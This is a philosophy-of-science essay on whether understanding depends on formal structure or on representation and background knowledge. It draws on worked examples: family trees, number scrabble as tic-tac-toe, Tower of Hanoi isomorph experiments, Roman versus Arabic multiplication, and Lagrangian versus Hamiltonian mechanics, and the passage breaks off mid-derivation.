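# Whether understanding depends on representation and background knowledge rather than formal structure

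## Formal structure, representation and what it is to understand

Two descriptions can contain the same information, yet one can be much easier to understand than the other. Philosophers of science and cognitive psychologists have long disagreed about what this implies about understanding. Some think that understanding a thing consists in grasping how its parts relate. Others think that it also depends on how those relations are represented and on what the reader already knows.

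A family tree shows the problem in small. Here is a chart of one family, with parents above their children:

```
          Ada
         /   \
      Ben     Cleo
     /   \       \
   Dan   Eve     Finn
```

Here is the same family as a shuffled list of parent-child pairs: Cleo–Finn, Ada–Ben, Ben–Eve, Ada–Cleo, Ben–Dan. Anyone looking for Finn's cousins will prefer the chart, although every line in it corresponds to a pair in the list.

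What the chart and the list share is a formal structure: the pattern of relations among the parts of a thing, whatever the parts happen to be. The pattern here is that one person has two children, one of whom has two children and the other one. It survives a change of names. It even survives a change of subject, since a small company in which Ada manages Ben and Cleo, and so on down, has the same shape. The technical word for such a match is isomorphism, a one-to-one matching of the parts of two things that preserves every relation between them. For two families it is a matching *f* that pairs each person in one with exactly one person in the other, leaves nobody out, and meets this condition:

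*x* is a parent of *y* if and only if *f*(*x*) is a parent of *f*(*y*).

Mathematicians apply the same requirement to operations such as addition. Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, states the condition as *f*(*x*₁ ∗ *x*₂) = *f*(*x*₁) ⊗ *f*(*x*₂). That is, combining two things and translating the result gives the same answer as translating each and then combining them. Logarithms meet this condition because log(*xy*) = log *x* + log *y*, and for centuries people used this with printed tables to replace multiplication with addition.

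Isaac points out that "the same structure" means nothing until someone says which relations have to match. The whole numbers and the fractions can be paired off one to one, so they are isomorphic as bare collections. They are not isomorphic as ordered collections, because there is another fraction between any two fractions but no whole number between 2 and 3. Bertrand Russell had held that perception teaches us only the structure of the outside world. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that anyone free to choose the relations afterwards can find any structure in any collection with the right number of members, so Russell's claim reduces to a claim about how many things there are. Isaac seems right to think that this objection has no force against someone who names the relations in advance, such as parenthood in the case of the family.

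### The same information, different work

The standard terms for comparing the chart with the list come from Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon's *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987). Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader can infer all the information in each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever a reader can infer easily and quickly from the explicit content of one, they can infer just as easily and quickly from the explicit content of the other.

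A representation in this sense is a particular way of writing, drawing or encoding some content, together with the mental operations a reader performs on it. Larkin and Simon concede that "easily" and "quickly" are not precise terms, because both depend on which operations the reader can perform and how fast.

To find Finn's cousins from the list, a reader makes four passes: one for Finn's parent (Cleo), one for Cleo's parent (Ada), one for Ada's other child (Ben), and one for Ben's children (Dan and Eve). This is a nuisance with five pairs. In a family of 200, with one recorded parent for everybody except the common ancestor, the list has 199 pairs, and four passes can mean nearly 800 readings. On the chart, the reader has to find Finn but then follows only five lines, however many other relatives there are. Larkin and Simon attribute the advantage to location, because a drawing tends to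 group the things a reader needs together, while a list may scatter them.

Two representations can be computationally equivalent even if one is slower to use. In *On the Forms of Mental Representation* (1978), Simon allowed for an extended sense of equivalence in which one system may take a fixed multiple of the other's time. A reader who takes three times as long over everything is equivalent in this sense, but the list is not, because its disadvantage grows with the size of the family.

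Charts are not always better than lists. Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences*, imagines a university that shelves its student files by number. Archivists can fetch a file at once if the student gives the number, but must search the whole basement if the student has forgotten it. Shelving by name solves that problem, but each new file then needs a gap in the right place. The family list is also easy to add to, because one can record a birth by writing another pair at the end, while the chart may need redrawing. Waszek concludes that one can compare two representations only by considering each together with a way of using it. The same geometrical diagram may therefore count as one representation for a novice and another for an expert.

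Background knowledge matters here, meaning the concepts, facts and practised skills a reader has before meeting a description. A member of the family needs neither chart nor list. Simon's example of a basic operation in human memory is finding the father of John, and Finn's aunt can find Finn's father in the same way, without looking anything up. Larkin and Simon give examples from reading and chess. Someone who reads Russian fluently in Cyrillic letters and English fluently in Roman ones has great difficulty reading Russian in Roman letters, although the letters correspond almost one to one. (They add that Serbs and Croats can hardly read each other's newspapers, which is a poor example, since Serbian schools teach both alphabets.) On a chessboard, a strong player sees a clear column running towards the opponent's side where a beginner sees several empty squares. Physics students who refuse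 to draw diagrams may be behaving sensibly, because a diagram is of little use to them if they have not learned to reach physical conclusions from it.

### Effort or understanding

None of this settles how much presentation matters. The weaker claim is that representation and background knowledge change how much effort understanding takes. The stronger claim is that they change what a reader understands, or whether the reader understands anything.

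Larkin and Simon, who supported their argument by comparing computer models of problem solving, mostly defend the weaker claim. They hold that a good diagram contains no extra information and that its advantages are computational. Yet they also argue that people will fail to recognise that something they know is relevant if the problem is presented in a form that their practised rules do not fit. Such a reader is stuck rather than slow. A defender of the weaker claim can reply that the reader would succeed with enough time and training, and the disagreement is largely about whether that counts. Informational equivalence concerns what someone could infer in principle, with unlimited patience and memory. Actual readers have limits, and a task that is laborious with a list of five pairs becomes impossible at some point before the list reaches five million. The best evidence for the stronger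 claim would be a gap in understanding that remains after the reader has had all the time and paper they want. Hunt (2020), in *Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations*, argues that physics supplies such gaps, in theories that translate into each other without loss but still give different understandings of the same events.

The choice between the claims matters in practice to anyone who must explain a trained neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems. Training produces a very long list of numbers which, together with the rules for doing arithmetic on them, completely specifies what the network computes. Simon remarked in 1978 that it is much easier to find out in detail what happens inside a computer than inside a brain, and anyone who has the network's file can inspect every number and repeat every step. People still do not understand why the network answers as it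 does, or in what kinds of case it will go wrong, because they have no quick operations for answering such questions from billions of numbers. If only the weaker claim is true, an explanation of the network saves labour, and any accurate one will serve a patient reader. If the stronger claim is true, the explanation has to fit a particular reader, and a perfectly accurate description may explain nothing to that person. The network also poses a difficulty that the family tree does not, because a description of a large network that is short enough to read will normally leave a great deal out, and so will no longer be informationally equivalent to the network.

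### The case for structure alone

Many philosophers would reply that all this concerns teaching and has no bearing on what understanding is. On their view, a person understands something when they grasp how its parts fit together, and the chart, list or equation is only a way of presenting it. *Understanding* (2021), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the field, likewise starts from the idea that what people understand are connections or relations. It also describes John Greco's distinction between the thing a person understands and the vehicle by which they understand it. A good map of Midtown Manhattan, for example, is a vehicle for understanding the layout of the streets, and someone using a map in different colours comes to understand the same layout.

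Rudolf Carnap took the thought much further in a 1928 book. As Pincock explains in *Carnap's Logical Structure of the World*, Carnap wanted to put every scientific statement into purely structural form, and he used the railway stations of Eurasia to show how. Given a complete map of the connections between stations, one can pick out each station by its place in the network, without any names. Carnap held that whatever belongs to the material and not to the structure is "in the final analysis, subjective". More recent writers on explanation seldom go so far, but according to Hunt's *Epistemic Dependence & Understanding*, several of them assume that differences in presentation are "merely pragmatic". Hunt calls their position explanationism and his own rival view conceptualism.

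There are good reasons to think that understanding depends on formal structure rather than on representation or background knowledge. Scientists want explanations that are correct for everybody, and if understanding varied with typography and schooling, it would be hard to say what they had achieved by explaining something. Also, someone who could answer questions about Finn's cousins from the chart, but not from the same facts listed as pairs, might seem to have learned the chart rather than the family relationships.

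But structure alone is not enough for understanding. In *Principia Mathematical Aspects*, a chapter of his philosophical autobiography, Russell imagines a sentence in a language of which one knows only the grammar and the logical words. The sentence may have infinitely many meanings, all with the same logical structure, so a reader who has that structure exactly right still has no idea what the sentence is about. A structuralist can accept this and say that people understand the structure of particular things, which they must be able to identify. But then understanding also depends on the reader's prior knowledge.

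The word "grasp" is a greater difficulty. Somebody holding the shuffled list has the whole structure of the family, since the list leaves nothing out. If that person does not yet grasp the structure, grasping it must take more than having it, and the obvious candidate is being able to use it.

### What a reader can do

Several philosophers have drawn that conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Catherine Elgin, Henk de Regt and Daniel Wilkenfeld hold that people who grasp how things connect can do things that others cannot. Car mechanics who understand engines can make sense of one they have never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the rest. This suggests a test with three kinds of task, and the family provides an easy example of each.

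- **Answering a new question.** How is Eve related to Finn? They are cousins.
- **Predicting the effect of a change.** Suppose that Cleo turns out to be Ben's daughter and not his sister. Finn is then Dan's nephew, no longer his cousin.
- **Finding an error.** Suppose that someone adds the pair Finn–Ada. Ada becomes her own great-grandmother. On the chart the new line runs from the bottom back to the top, while in the list the pair looks like any other.

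The questions have to be new to the reader, or the reader could pass the test from memory. Someone can use this test without accepting the ability account, on which understanding something just is having abilities of this kind. Kareem Khalifa, for example, grants that understanding involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial", no different from those that ordinary scientific knowledge requires. He could still accept a reader's performance on the test as evidence of understanding.

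Asking readers whether they feel that they understand is a much worse test. De Regt argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly wrong. The risk of being misled is greatest when presentation is at issue, because a tidy chart with a mistake in it may well satisfy readers more than a correct list.

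When two descriptions supposedly differ only in presentation, the first question is whether they really have the same structure. In many family charts the eldest child stands on the left. If the chart above follows that custom, it records that Ben is older than Cleo. The shuffled list does not, so a reader may do better with the chart because of the extra fact. Simon gives a subtler example, the Necker cube, a flat line drawing of a transparent cube that a viewer can see with either of two faces in front. One can recover the drawing from the solid cube that the viewer sees, but cannot tell from the drawing which cube the viewer sees, so the two are not informationally equivalent even though they seem alike.

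The other question is whether the chart changes the reader's understanding or only the effort required. For Ada's family, leaving birth order aside, it changes only the effort. A reader with the list and a pencil can draw the chart and then do everything the chart's owner can. But the reader must know what a family tree looks like and think of drawing one. A reader without that knowledge has to keep searching through the list.

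## A number game with the same structure as tic-tac-toe

In number scrabble, two players take turns to claim a number from 1 to 9, and each number can go to only one player. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Herbert Simon published the game in 1969, according to Waszek, and it is tic-tac-toe in disguise. To see this, write the numbers in a square:

```
 2 | 7 | 6
---+---+---
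 9 | 5 | 1
---+---+---
 4 | 3 | 8
```

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. The two games would still differ if any other three numbers also added up to 15, but sorting the possibilities by their largest number rules this out. If the largest is 9, the other two must add up to 6, so they are 1 and 5 or 2 and 4. If it is 8, they are 1 and 6, 2 and 5, or 3 and 4. If it is 7, they are 2 and 6 or 3 and 5. If it is 6, they are 4 and 5. No three different numbers up to 5 add up to 15. There are therefore eight winning triples, and the square has eight lines, so three numbers win if and only if they lie on a line. This makes the games isomorphic, because the relation that has to match is which triples win.

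Here is one game in both forms.

| Move | With numbers | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| A takes 2 | Nothing to add yet | Top left corner |
| B takes 5 | Nothing to add yet | Centre |
| A takes 8 | 2 + 8 = 10, so A needs 5, which B has | Opposite corner, with B in between |
| B takes 6 | 5 + 6 = 11, so B needs 4 | Top right corner, threatening a diagonal |
| A takes 4 | Stops B; 2 + 4 needs 9 and 4 + 8 needs 3, and both are free | Blocks the diagonal and opens two lines |

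B can now take 3 or 9 but not both, so A wins on the next turn. This is the position, first as a number player has it and then as a tic-tac-toe player does:

```
A holds 2, 4, 8          A |   | B
B holds 5, 6            ---+---+---
Free: 1, 3, 7, 9           | B |
                        ---+---+---
                         A |   | A
```

On the grid, anyone who knows tic-tac-toe sees the two open lines at a glance. With numbers, B has to add each of A's pairs in turn, subtract the sum from 15 and check whether the result is free. Three numbers make three pairs, but four make six, and a careful player has to check both sides' pairs before every move. Some pairs can't be completed, since a player with 1 and 2 would need a 12.

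B's mistake was to take 6. Any of the free odd numbers, which are the four sides of the grid, would have saved the game. On the grid, the sides look alike, as do the corners, so someone who finds the right reply once can easily turn it into a rule. In the number game, the corners become the even numbers, and nothing about adding up to 15 suggests that 2, 4, 6 and 8 are interchangeable. A player can discover this by listing all eight triples and counting how many contain each number. The number 5 is in four of them, each even number is in three, and each of the other odd numbers is in two.

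### Where the extra work comes from

Larkin and Simon divide problem solving into search (finding the facts a rule needs), recognition (matching those facts to the rule's conditions) and inference (drawing the conclusion). They counted the steps in a pulley problem, using a computer program that worked from either a list of sentences or a simulated diagram.

A weight of 1 unit hangs from a rope that runs over pulley A and down to a second weight. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B, then down under pulley C and up to the ceiling. The second weight also hangs from pulley C. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling, and the ropes and pulleys have no weight or friction. How heavy is the second weight if nothing moves?

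1. The first weight hangs from one side of the first rope, so that side carries 1.
2. The other side of the same rope also carries 1.
3. Pulley A bears both sides, so the rope that holds it up carries 2.
4. That rope still carries 2 on the far side of pulley B.
5. It also carries 2 on the far side of pulley C.
6. Two stretches of rope hold up pulley C, so the rope below it carries 4.
7. The second weight hangs from that rope and from the first one, so it weighs 4 + 1 = 5.

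The program makes the same inferences in both versions, applying the same four rules of physics in the same seven steps, but the search differs. With the list of sentences, the program examines 138 items. The first step takes 25, because the rule for a weight on a single rope applies only if no other rope supports the weight, and the program has to go through the whole list to check. The last step takes 31. With the diagram, the program finds what it needs next at the place it has just reached or a neighbouring one. It makes a few false starts, such as trying to add two tensions when it has a value for only one, but these fail at once.

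Recognition hardly matters in the pulley problem, but it dominates Larkin and Simon's other example, a proof that two triangles between parallel lines are congruent. The problem as worded mentions no angles, but the theorems needed to solve it are about angles. Before the program could use them, it had to add 40 items to its list, for the points, line segments, angles and triangles that a person would see in a drawing. The geometrical reasoning then added only five. Larkin and Simon assume that people see the 40 with almost no effort when they look at a drawing. Number scrabble has both drawbacks, because a player has to search through pairs of numbers and do the sum before recognising a threat.

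Waszek doubts that Larkin and Simon really compared a list with a diagram. Their "diagram" was a set of places in computer memory. Each place held the facts about one part of the apparatus and was linked to the parts it touches. A table could supply the same links. People also use a drawing to find the lowest weight or notice a symmetry, and the model covers neither. In the geometry example, the program found the angles by a slow search, but Larkin and Simon then treated the results as if they had taken no computation. Waszek says this might look like cheating, though it makes sense if a representation is just a set of quick operations. But then a drawing might rank differently when used for something else.

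Experiments with tic-tac-toe support him. In *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes*, Zhang (1993) had 80 students play against a computer, 20 on each of four versions of the game. One was the ordinary grid and one was number scrabble. In the other two, players chose among nine large circles containing small shapes or coloured dots, and won by taking three circles with a shape or colour in common. Each circle stood for a square of the grid, and each winning line had its own shape or colour, so the centre circle contained four, the corner circles three and the side circles two.

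The computer opened in a corner, so a student could draw only by taking the centre, then a side, and then blocking, as B should have done above. Students found this easiest on the grid, next easiest with colours, and hardest with shapes and numbers. In the number game, they favoured large numbers for their first move, perhaps because these seem to reach 15 sooner. With shapes and colours, they favoured circles with more items in them, which led them correctly to the centre but then to a corner instead of a side.

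Zhang then changed the computer's opening move to the centre, so that students (15 per version) had to take two corners to draw. A preference for fuller circles now led to the right choice both times. Shapes, colours and the grid were about equally easy, and only the number game remained hard. The shapes had moved up from joint last even though Zhang had not changed the display. The result also counts against the idea that the grid was easy merely because everyone has played tic-tac-toe, since nobody had played the shape and colour versions.

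Waszek's objection therefore refutes any general claim that diagrams are better than sentences, or grids better than numbers, but not a comparison that specifies the task and the method. A solver who works through the pulley problem with those four rules will search far less with the diagram. The number game was the hardest version, or tied for hardest, against both of Zhang's computer opponents. That ranking also depends on the players, because someone who has memorised the square can hear "six", picture the top right corner and play number scrabble as tic-tac-toe.

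### Monsters and globes

The best-known experiments of this kind use the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three disks of different sizes on three pegs. The solver must turn one arrangement into another by moving one disk at a time, taking only the top disk from a peg and never putting a disk on a smaller one. In the 1970s John Hayes and Simon disguised the puzzle as stories about a small, a medium and a large monster holding globes of the same three sizes. In the Monster Move version, the monsters pass globes to each other. In the Monster Change version, each monster keeps its globe but can change the globe's size.

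| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| A disk | A globe | A monster |
| The peg it is on | The monster who holds it | The size of the monster's globe |
| Only the smallest disk on a peg can move | A monster can pass on only the largest globe it holds | If globes are the same size, only the largest monster can change its globe |
| A disk cannot join a smaller disk | A globe cannot go to a monster with a larger globe | A monster cannot match the globe size of a larger monster |

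*Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) reports that Hayes and Simon found people took about twice as long over Monster Change as over Monster Move. It also reports that in 1985 Kenneth Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tested a wider range of versions, and the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the original puzzle with disks and pegs.

Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the gap to short-term memory. To check a move in Monster Move, a solver compares two globes the monsters are holding. In Monster Change, the solver must imagine a globe at its new size before comparing it with another. This slows each move, but not nearly enough to explain the total times. The larger effect is on planning. For most of the session, solvers moved slowly and ended up no closer to the goal than when they started. Then, usually in the last minute or so,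 they reached the solution quickly and almost without error, at about the same speed in every version. The timing of these last moves suggests that solvers could now plan two moves at once. By then they had practised the rules enough to free up some memory, which took longer in the harder versions.

That pattern favours the weaker claim that presentation changes only the effort required. People who solved the hard version finished it much as others finished the easy one. But for a long time, a modest extra load on memory kept them from planning, and anyone who had given up after ten minutes would have gained very little.

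Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, add that players don't have to remember some rules. For example, only the top disk can move, because the others are underneath it. In a version with cups of coffee, players also avoid certain illegal moves because those moves would spill the coffee, which a waiter should not do in front of a customer. This helps only players who know how waiters should behave.

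Each of the three disks can be on any of three pegs, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 legal arrangements, and the legal moves between them are the same in every version of the puzzle. But Lewis and Spoor (1993) point out in *Thinking With a Mouse* that physical disks can also be stacked in the wrong order. If illegal stacks count, the disks have 60 arrangements, while the monsters and their changing globes still have 27. So the versions are isomorphic in the moves the rules allow, but not in the moves a player might try. This difference cannot explain why the monster version is harder, because the disk version has more arrangements and is easier.

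Lewis and Spoor also found that the gap between the two puzzles shrinks when people work at a computer. They had 26 students solve the Tower of Hanoi and Monster Change, 20 of them by clicking on objects on a screen and six with pencil and paper. Monster Change took the pencil-and-paper group 42 minutes on average and the computer users about half as long. The Tower of Hanoi took longer on the screen because students clicked around freely and made more than 40 moves, compared with about ten on paper and a minimum of seven.

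Their explanation, unlike Kotovsky and Kushmerick's, is that people have a lifetime's experience of objects that move and almost none of objects that change size on command, so they can picture the result of moving a disk but not of a monster's change. A screen that shows the result at once makes picturing it unnecessary. In the 1985 experiments, a physical model with inflatable balloons had given untrained solvers little help, which Lewis and Spoor take as a sign that poor memory for the current position was not the problem. But the balloons were slow to operate, which could also explain why they helped so little.

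The sixteenfold difference should not be treated as a constant. Without a physical model or a screen, students took an average of 14 minutes to solve Monster Change in the 1985 work, 29 in Hayes and Simon's study, and 42 in Lewis and Spoor's, which tested very few people. In *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000) gave 37 people a dozen problems in each of three versions on the same computer interface, and average times stayed below about 100 seconds. Monster Move was still the hardest version and the disks the easiest. But the study did not include Monster Change, and its participants had much more practice.

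### What the players learned

Solution times measure effort. Testing whether presentation also affects understanding requires asking people what they know after they succeed. Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1998) did this with 90 students in *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms*. Each student played two of three versions of tic-tac-toe: the grid, the number game and the coloured dots. The computer moved first and played so that a student could draw only by taking corners (even numbers in the number game) with the first two moves and blocking after that. Students played until they had ten draws in a row, then wrote down their strategy.

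Students who began with numbers needed the most games and tended to learn a narrower strategy. Any even number works for the first move and any other even number for the second, but many number players found one sequence that worked, such as 2 and then 4, and repeated it. Zhang and colleagues classed a strategy as fixed if all ten draws followed the same sequence and the student's written account contained no hint of the symmetry. Fixed strategies were far more common with numbers than with the grid or the colours, and the difference was much too large to attribute to chance.

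The students' second games had a stranger result. Students who had already played with numbers, the worse representation, mastered the colours in fewer games than those who began with colours. Students who had already played with colours, the better representation, needed more games on the grid than those who began there. Zhang and colleagues suggest that someone who repeats a fixed sequence soon has ten draws, while someone who knows several good moves varies them and takes longer. On the colours, nine of the 15 students who had played with numbers first used a fixed strategy, compared with six of the 15 who had not. On the grid, three of the 15 who had played with colours first used one, compared with six of the 15 who began there. These differences fit the explanation, but neither is statistically significant.

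Students did not carry the structure of the game over from one version to the next, and their opening moves in the second game were no better than a beginner's. People who practise disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi improve from one version to another, but mostly without knowing why. Only two of Gunzelmann and Blessing's 37 participants could accurately describe what the versions had in common. *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000) reports that practice on a Move problem gave no advantage on the first Change problem and a clear advantage only by the third. It also reports no simple relation between what people could explain and how well they performed.

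The fixed strategies seem at first to support the stronger claim, that presentation changes what people understand. Two students who have each drawn ten games have done equally well, but if someone removed the 2, the student with the general rule would pick 4, 6 or 8, while the other would have to start again. They understand different things if understanding is tested by new questions and changed conditions.

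Zhang and colleagues did not run that test, and their classification may exaggerate the gap. Six of the 15 students who played on the grid before the colours also used a fixed strategy, though they almost certainly saw that the corners of a square are alike. They had found a strategy that worked and had no reason to change it. Some of the number players may have done the same without writing down what else they knew.

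It matters more that everyone stopped at ten draws. A patient player could work out the general rule by listing the eight triples and noticing that each even number appears in three of them. So the experiment supports the stronger claim only for people who stop once they have succeeded. People often do stop there, but the gap would disappear with unlimited time and paper.

As with the family list, having paper to write on helps the player most if they think of a better arrangement to draw. Larkin and Simon excluded redrawing from their comparison, although everyone they had watched attempt the pulley problem drew a sketch. Someone playing the number game who has never seen the magic square has no similar habit of sketching to rely on.

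## Roman and Arabic numerals, and mechanics written in two ways

Number scrabble is hard until a player thinks of drawing the square. Roman numerals have a similar reputation for making an easy thing difficult. Zhang and Norman treat it as obvious that 73 × 27 is easier than LXXIII × XXVII, although the two are the same multiplication. With Arabic numerals, the usual school method goes like this:

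```
     73
   × 27
   ----
    511    7 × 3 = 21: write 1, carry 2. 7 × 7 = 49, and 2 makes 51.
   1460    2 × 3 = 6. 2 × 7 = 14. Shift one place, since the 2 means 20.
   ----
   1971
```

Anyone doing this multiplication must know four products and how to carry, shift the second row and add the two rows. Other numbers need other products, so the method as a whole requires the times table, which Hunt (2022) counts as 100 facts in *Symmetry and Reformulation*. These facts are enough for numbers of any length, because a digit's place determines its value and the user multiplies only single digits.

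A Roman numeral is a sum. LXXIII means 50 + 10 + 10 + 1 + 1 + 1, so one can multiply every symbol in one numeral by every symbol in the other and collect the results. (Forms that subtract, such as IV, would complicate this, but one can write IIII instead.)

| × | L | X | X | I | I | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | D | C | C | X | X | X |
| **X** | D | C | C | X | X | X |
| **V** | CCL | L | L | V | V | V |
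| **I** | L | X | X | I | I | I |
| **I** | L | X | X | I | I | I |

That makes two D, six C, five L, ten X, three V and six I. The next step is to exchange small symbols for larger ones. Five I make a V, leaving one I and four V. The four V make two X, which brings the number of X to twelve. Ten X make two L, leaving two X and seven L. Six L make three C, leaving one L and nine C. Five C make a D, leaving four C and three D. Two D make an M, leaving one D. The result is MDCCCCLXXI, more commonly written MCMLXXI, which is 1971.

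This takes a lot of writing but little knowledge. The table has 30 entries but only nine different products, and rows for repeated symbols can be copied. For Roman multiplication in general, Hunt counts 49 products, one for each pair of the seven symbols, and seven rules for simplifying the result. There is no addition table to learn, because one adds two Roman numerals by pooling their symbols and applying the same rules. If one drops the trivial products and counts 3 × 7 and 7 × 3 as one fact, the Arabic multiplication table has 36 products and the Roman one 21. The Roman products are also easy to remember, since each is 1, 5 or 25, usually followed by zeros.

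*Learning and understanding numeral systems* (Lengnink and Schlimm, 2010) cites a 2008 paper by Schlimm and Neth as showing that Roman numerals have no limitations in principle for basic arithmetic. The Romans did not do sums in writing. They used an abacus or a counting board with dried beans, according to *Ancient Roman teaching methods help modern school children learn maths* (2017), which describes a University of Reading project where pupils tried multiplication, division and compound interest with Roman numerals. On a board with a column for each symbol, the collected symbols above would be 32 beans, and each exchange would replace five beans, or two, with one in the next column. Comparing the two systems by written calculation therefore favours Arabic numerals, whose users calculate in writing.

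For this multiplication, the two systems have the same structure. Multiplying the Roman numerals for 73 and 27 gives the Roman numeral for 1971. The systems don't match for all numbers, because Roman numerals have no zero and run out of symbols for very large quantities. Each system also makes some things easier to see. The longer of two Arabic whole numbers is always the larger, whereas XXXVIII is less than L. But III shows its quantity in its three strokes, while the shape of 3 does not.

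### When a rewriting matters

Suppose somebody keeps Arabic numerals but writes V for 5. In the sum above, 51 becomes V1 and 511 becomes V11. The person has to learn one new symbol, but every product, carry and shift works as before. Hunt gives this as an example of a notational variant, a rewriting that changes the symbols but not what a user must know to solve a problem.

He contrasts it with rewritings that do make a difference. His criterion, which is the core of his conceptualism, is that a rewriting changes someone's understanding if and only if it changes what they need to know, or what is enough for them to know, to solve the problem. A small example from his paper on symmetry is finding the size of a product regardless of its sign. For −8 and 7, one can multiply to get −56 and then drop the minus sign, or drop it first and multiply 8 by 7. Someone who drops it first doesn't need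 to know how signs combine.

Hunt also uses an old puzzle in which a different method saves more work. Two trains start 50 miles apart and travel towards each other at 25 miles per hour, while a bird flies back and forth between them at 100 miles per hour. How far does the bird fly before the trains meet? One method is to add up its trips. The bird and the oncoming train approach each other at 125 miles per hour, so the first trip takes 0.4 hours and covers 40 miles. The trains are then 30 miles apart, so the next trip is three-fifths as long, as is each trip compared with the one before. The total is the infinite series 40 + 24 + 14.4 + …, which adds up to 100 miles. The other method is to notice that the trains meet after an hour, in which the bird flies 100 miles. This method requires no knowledge of the separate trips or of how to add an infinite series, and it would work even if the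 bird flew in loops.

An obvious objection to the criterion is that a person who writes V for 5 must learn that V means five, so every change of notation seems to count as a change in understanding. Hunt answers with the philosopher Allan Gibbard's account of meaning. On this account, "Dogs bark" and "die Hunde bellen" mean the same because a person would plan to use the first as an English speaker in exactly the situations where they would plan to use the second as a German speaker. Two methods are likewise notational variants if every step in one matches a step that the user would take at the same point in the other. Writing V for 5 meets this condition, but Roman multiplication does not, because no single step in it corresponds to 7 × 7 = 49.

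Effort plays no part in the test, so the test can help in choosing between the weaker claim, about effort, and the stronger one, about understanding itself. Mirror writing is very hard to read, but it is a notational variant of ordinary writing. In relativity, physicists can give time a plus sign and space a minus sign, or the reverse. They disagree, sometimes passionately, about which to use, and many find it hard to work with the convention they did not learn. Hunt regards these as differences in convenience. He rejects instrumentalism, the view that reformulations have only practical value, partly because it cannot explain why such conventions seem trivial when they make so much practical difference. Convenience also varies with the user. Someone with a program that solves integrals may prefer a long calculation to a short one that uses unfamiliar mathematics.

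It is less clear that everything Hunt's criterion counts as a difference in understanding really is one. By his criterion, a person who drops the minus sign before multiplying understands the answer differently from one who drops it afterwards. He accepts that some differences matter far more than others, and doubts that there is a general way to measure how much. It is also unclear whether users of Roman and Arabic numerals understand 73 × 27 differently. A patient user of Roman numerals can answer any question about it that a user of Arabic numerals can, so the case supports the stronger claim only if reaching the same answer by a different route counts as understanding it differently. Hunt argues from physics that it can.

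### One explanation, two ways of understanding it

The argument is against explanationism, the view that a theory of how we know explanations already covers everything philosophically important about understanding why something happens. Khalifa's *EMU Defended* presents this view as a challenge to recent philosophers of understanding to show that their work adds something to older ideas about explanation. As Hunt describes Khalifa's account, people can understand an event better by learning more of the correct explanations and how these are related, or by coming to know them more as scientists do, by considering plausible alternatives and comparing them.

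Explanationism has proved hard to refute. Stephen Grimm proposed that understanding is an ability to predict how changing one thing would change another. Khalifa replied that James Woodward's theory of explanation already covers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Peter Lipton described people who seem to gain understanding without an explanation, for example by learning that something had to happen. Khalifa replied that in each case there is an explanation that would give them the same understanding and more. In *Should friends and frenemies of understanding be friends?* (2022), Khalifa looked for ways to combine his account with that of de Regt, a former opponent. The combination he proposes concerns how scientists consider and evaluate explanations, so it does not answer Hunt, whose cases involve only one explanation.

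Hunt's argument goes as follows:

1. Two formulations of a theory are equivalent if each translates into the other without loss of physical information and both predict the same measurements. They then describe the same facts.
2. An explanation of an event consists of facts about the world, such as the causes and laws responsible for it.
3. Equivalent formulations therefore give the same explanation of the event.
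4. Yet someone can understand the event through one formulation without being able to understand it through the other. Even proving that the two are equivalent takes real mathematical insight.
5. So understanding can differ where explanation does not, and explanationism is false.

The argument is weakest in the move from the fourth step to the conclusion. Someone who understands "die Hunde bellen" may not understand "dogs bark", but nobody would infer that German and English speakers understand different things about dogs. Hunt has to show that the formulations differ by more than language, so his argument depends mostly on his criterion. His main example comes from classical mechanics.

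### A particle and a centre of force

Lagrangian mechanics describes a moving object by its position and velocity, and Hamiltonian mechanics by its position and momentum. Suppose a particle of mass *m* moves in a plane under a force directed towards or away from a fixed centre, as a planet does under the sun's attraction. Its distance *r* from the centre and an angle *θ* give its position. The distance changes at a rate *u*, and the angle at a rate *ω*, the angular velocity. The potential energy *V*(*r*) depends only on the distance and has slope *V*′(*r*).

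The Lagrangian is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy:

*L* = ½*m*(*u*² + *r*²*ω*²) − *V*(*r*)

Each coordinate has a momentum, which is the slope of *L* with respect to that coordinate's velocity. For the distance it is *mu*, and for the angle it is *mr*²*ω*, the angular momentum. The law of motion is that each momentum changes at a rate equal to the slope of *L* with respect to the coordinate itself, with the other coordinate and both velocities held fixed. The angle *θ* does not appear in *L* at all, so that slope is zero and the angular momentum never changes. Call its constant value *α*. For the distance, the law gives:

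rate of change of *mu* = *mrω*² − *V*′(*r*)

This still contains the angular velocity, which is not constant. When a planet moves closer to the sun, *r* falls and *ω* has to rise to keep *mr*²*ω* the same. A person using the Lagrangian therefore still has to handle two changing quantities.

The Hamiltonian is the total energy expressed in terms of momenta. With *p* for *mu* and the constant *α* for the angular momentum, it is:

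*H* = *p*²/2*m* + *α*²/2*mr*² + *V*(*r*)

Only the distance *r* and its momentum *p* are left to vary, so the problem is the same as that of a particle moving along a line, with *α*²/2*mr*² added to its potential energy. The momentum changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of *H* with respect to *r*, which is *α*²/*mr*³ − *V*′(*r*). One can also learn about the orbit without solving any equation. If the force is gravity, *V*(*r*) = −*k*/*r* for some constant *k*, and the sum of the last two terms of *H* is lowest at *r* = *α*²/*mk*. A planet that is at this distance and moving neither inwards nor outwards travels in a circle.

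It is tempting to use the same shortcut with the Lagrangian. Since *ω* = *α*/*mr*², one can remove the angular velocity from *L*:

*L* = ½*mu*² + *α*²/2*mr*² − *V*(*r*)

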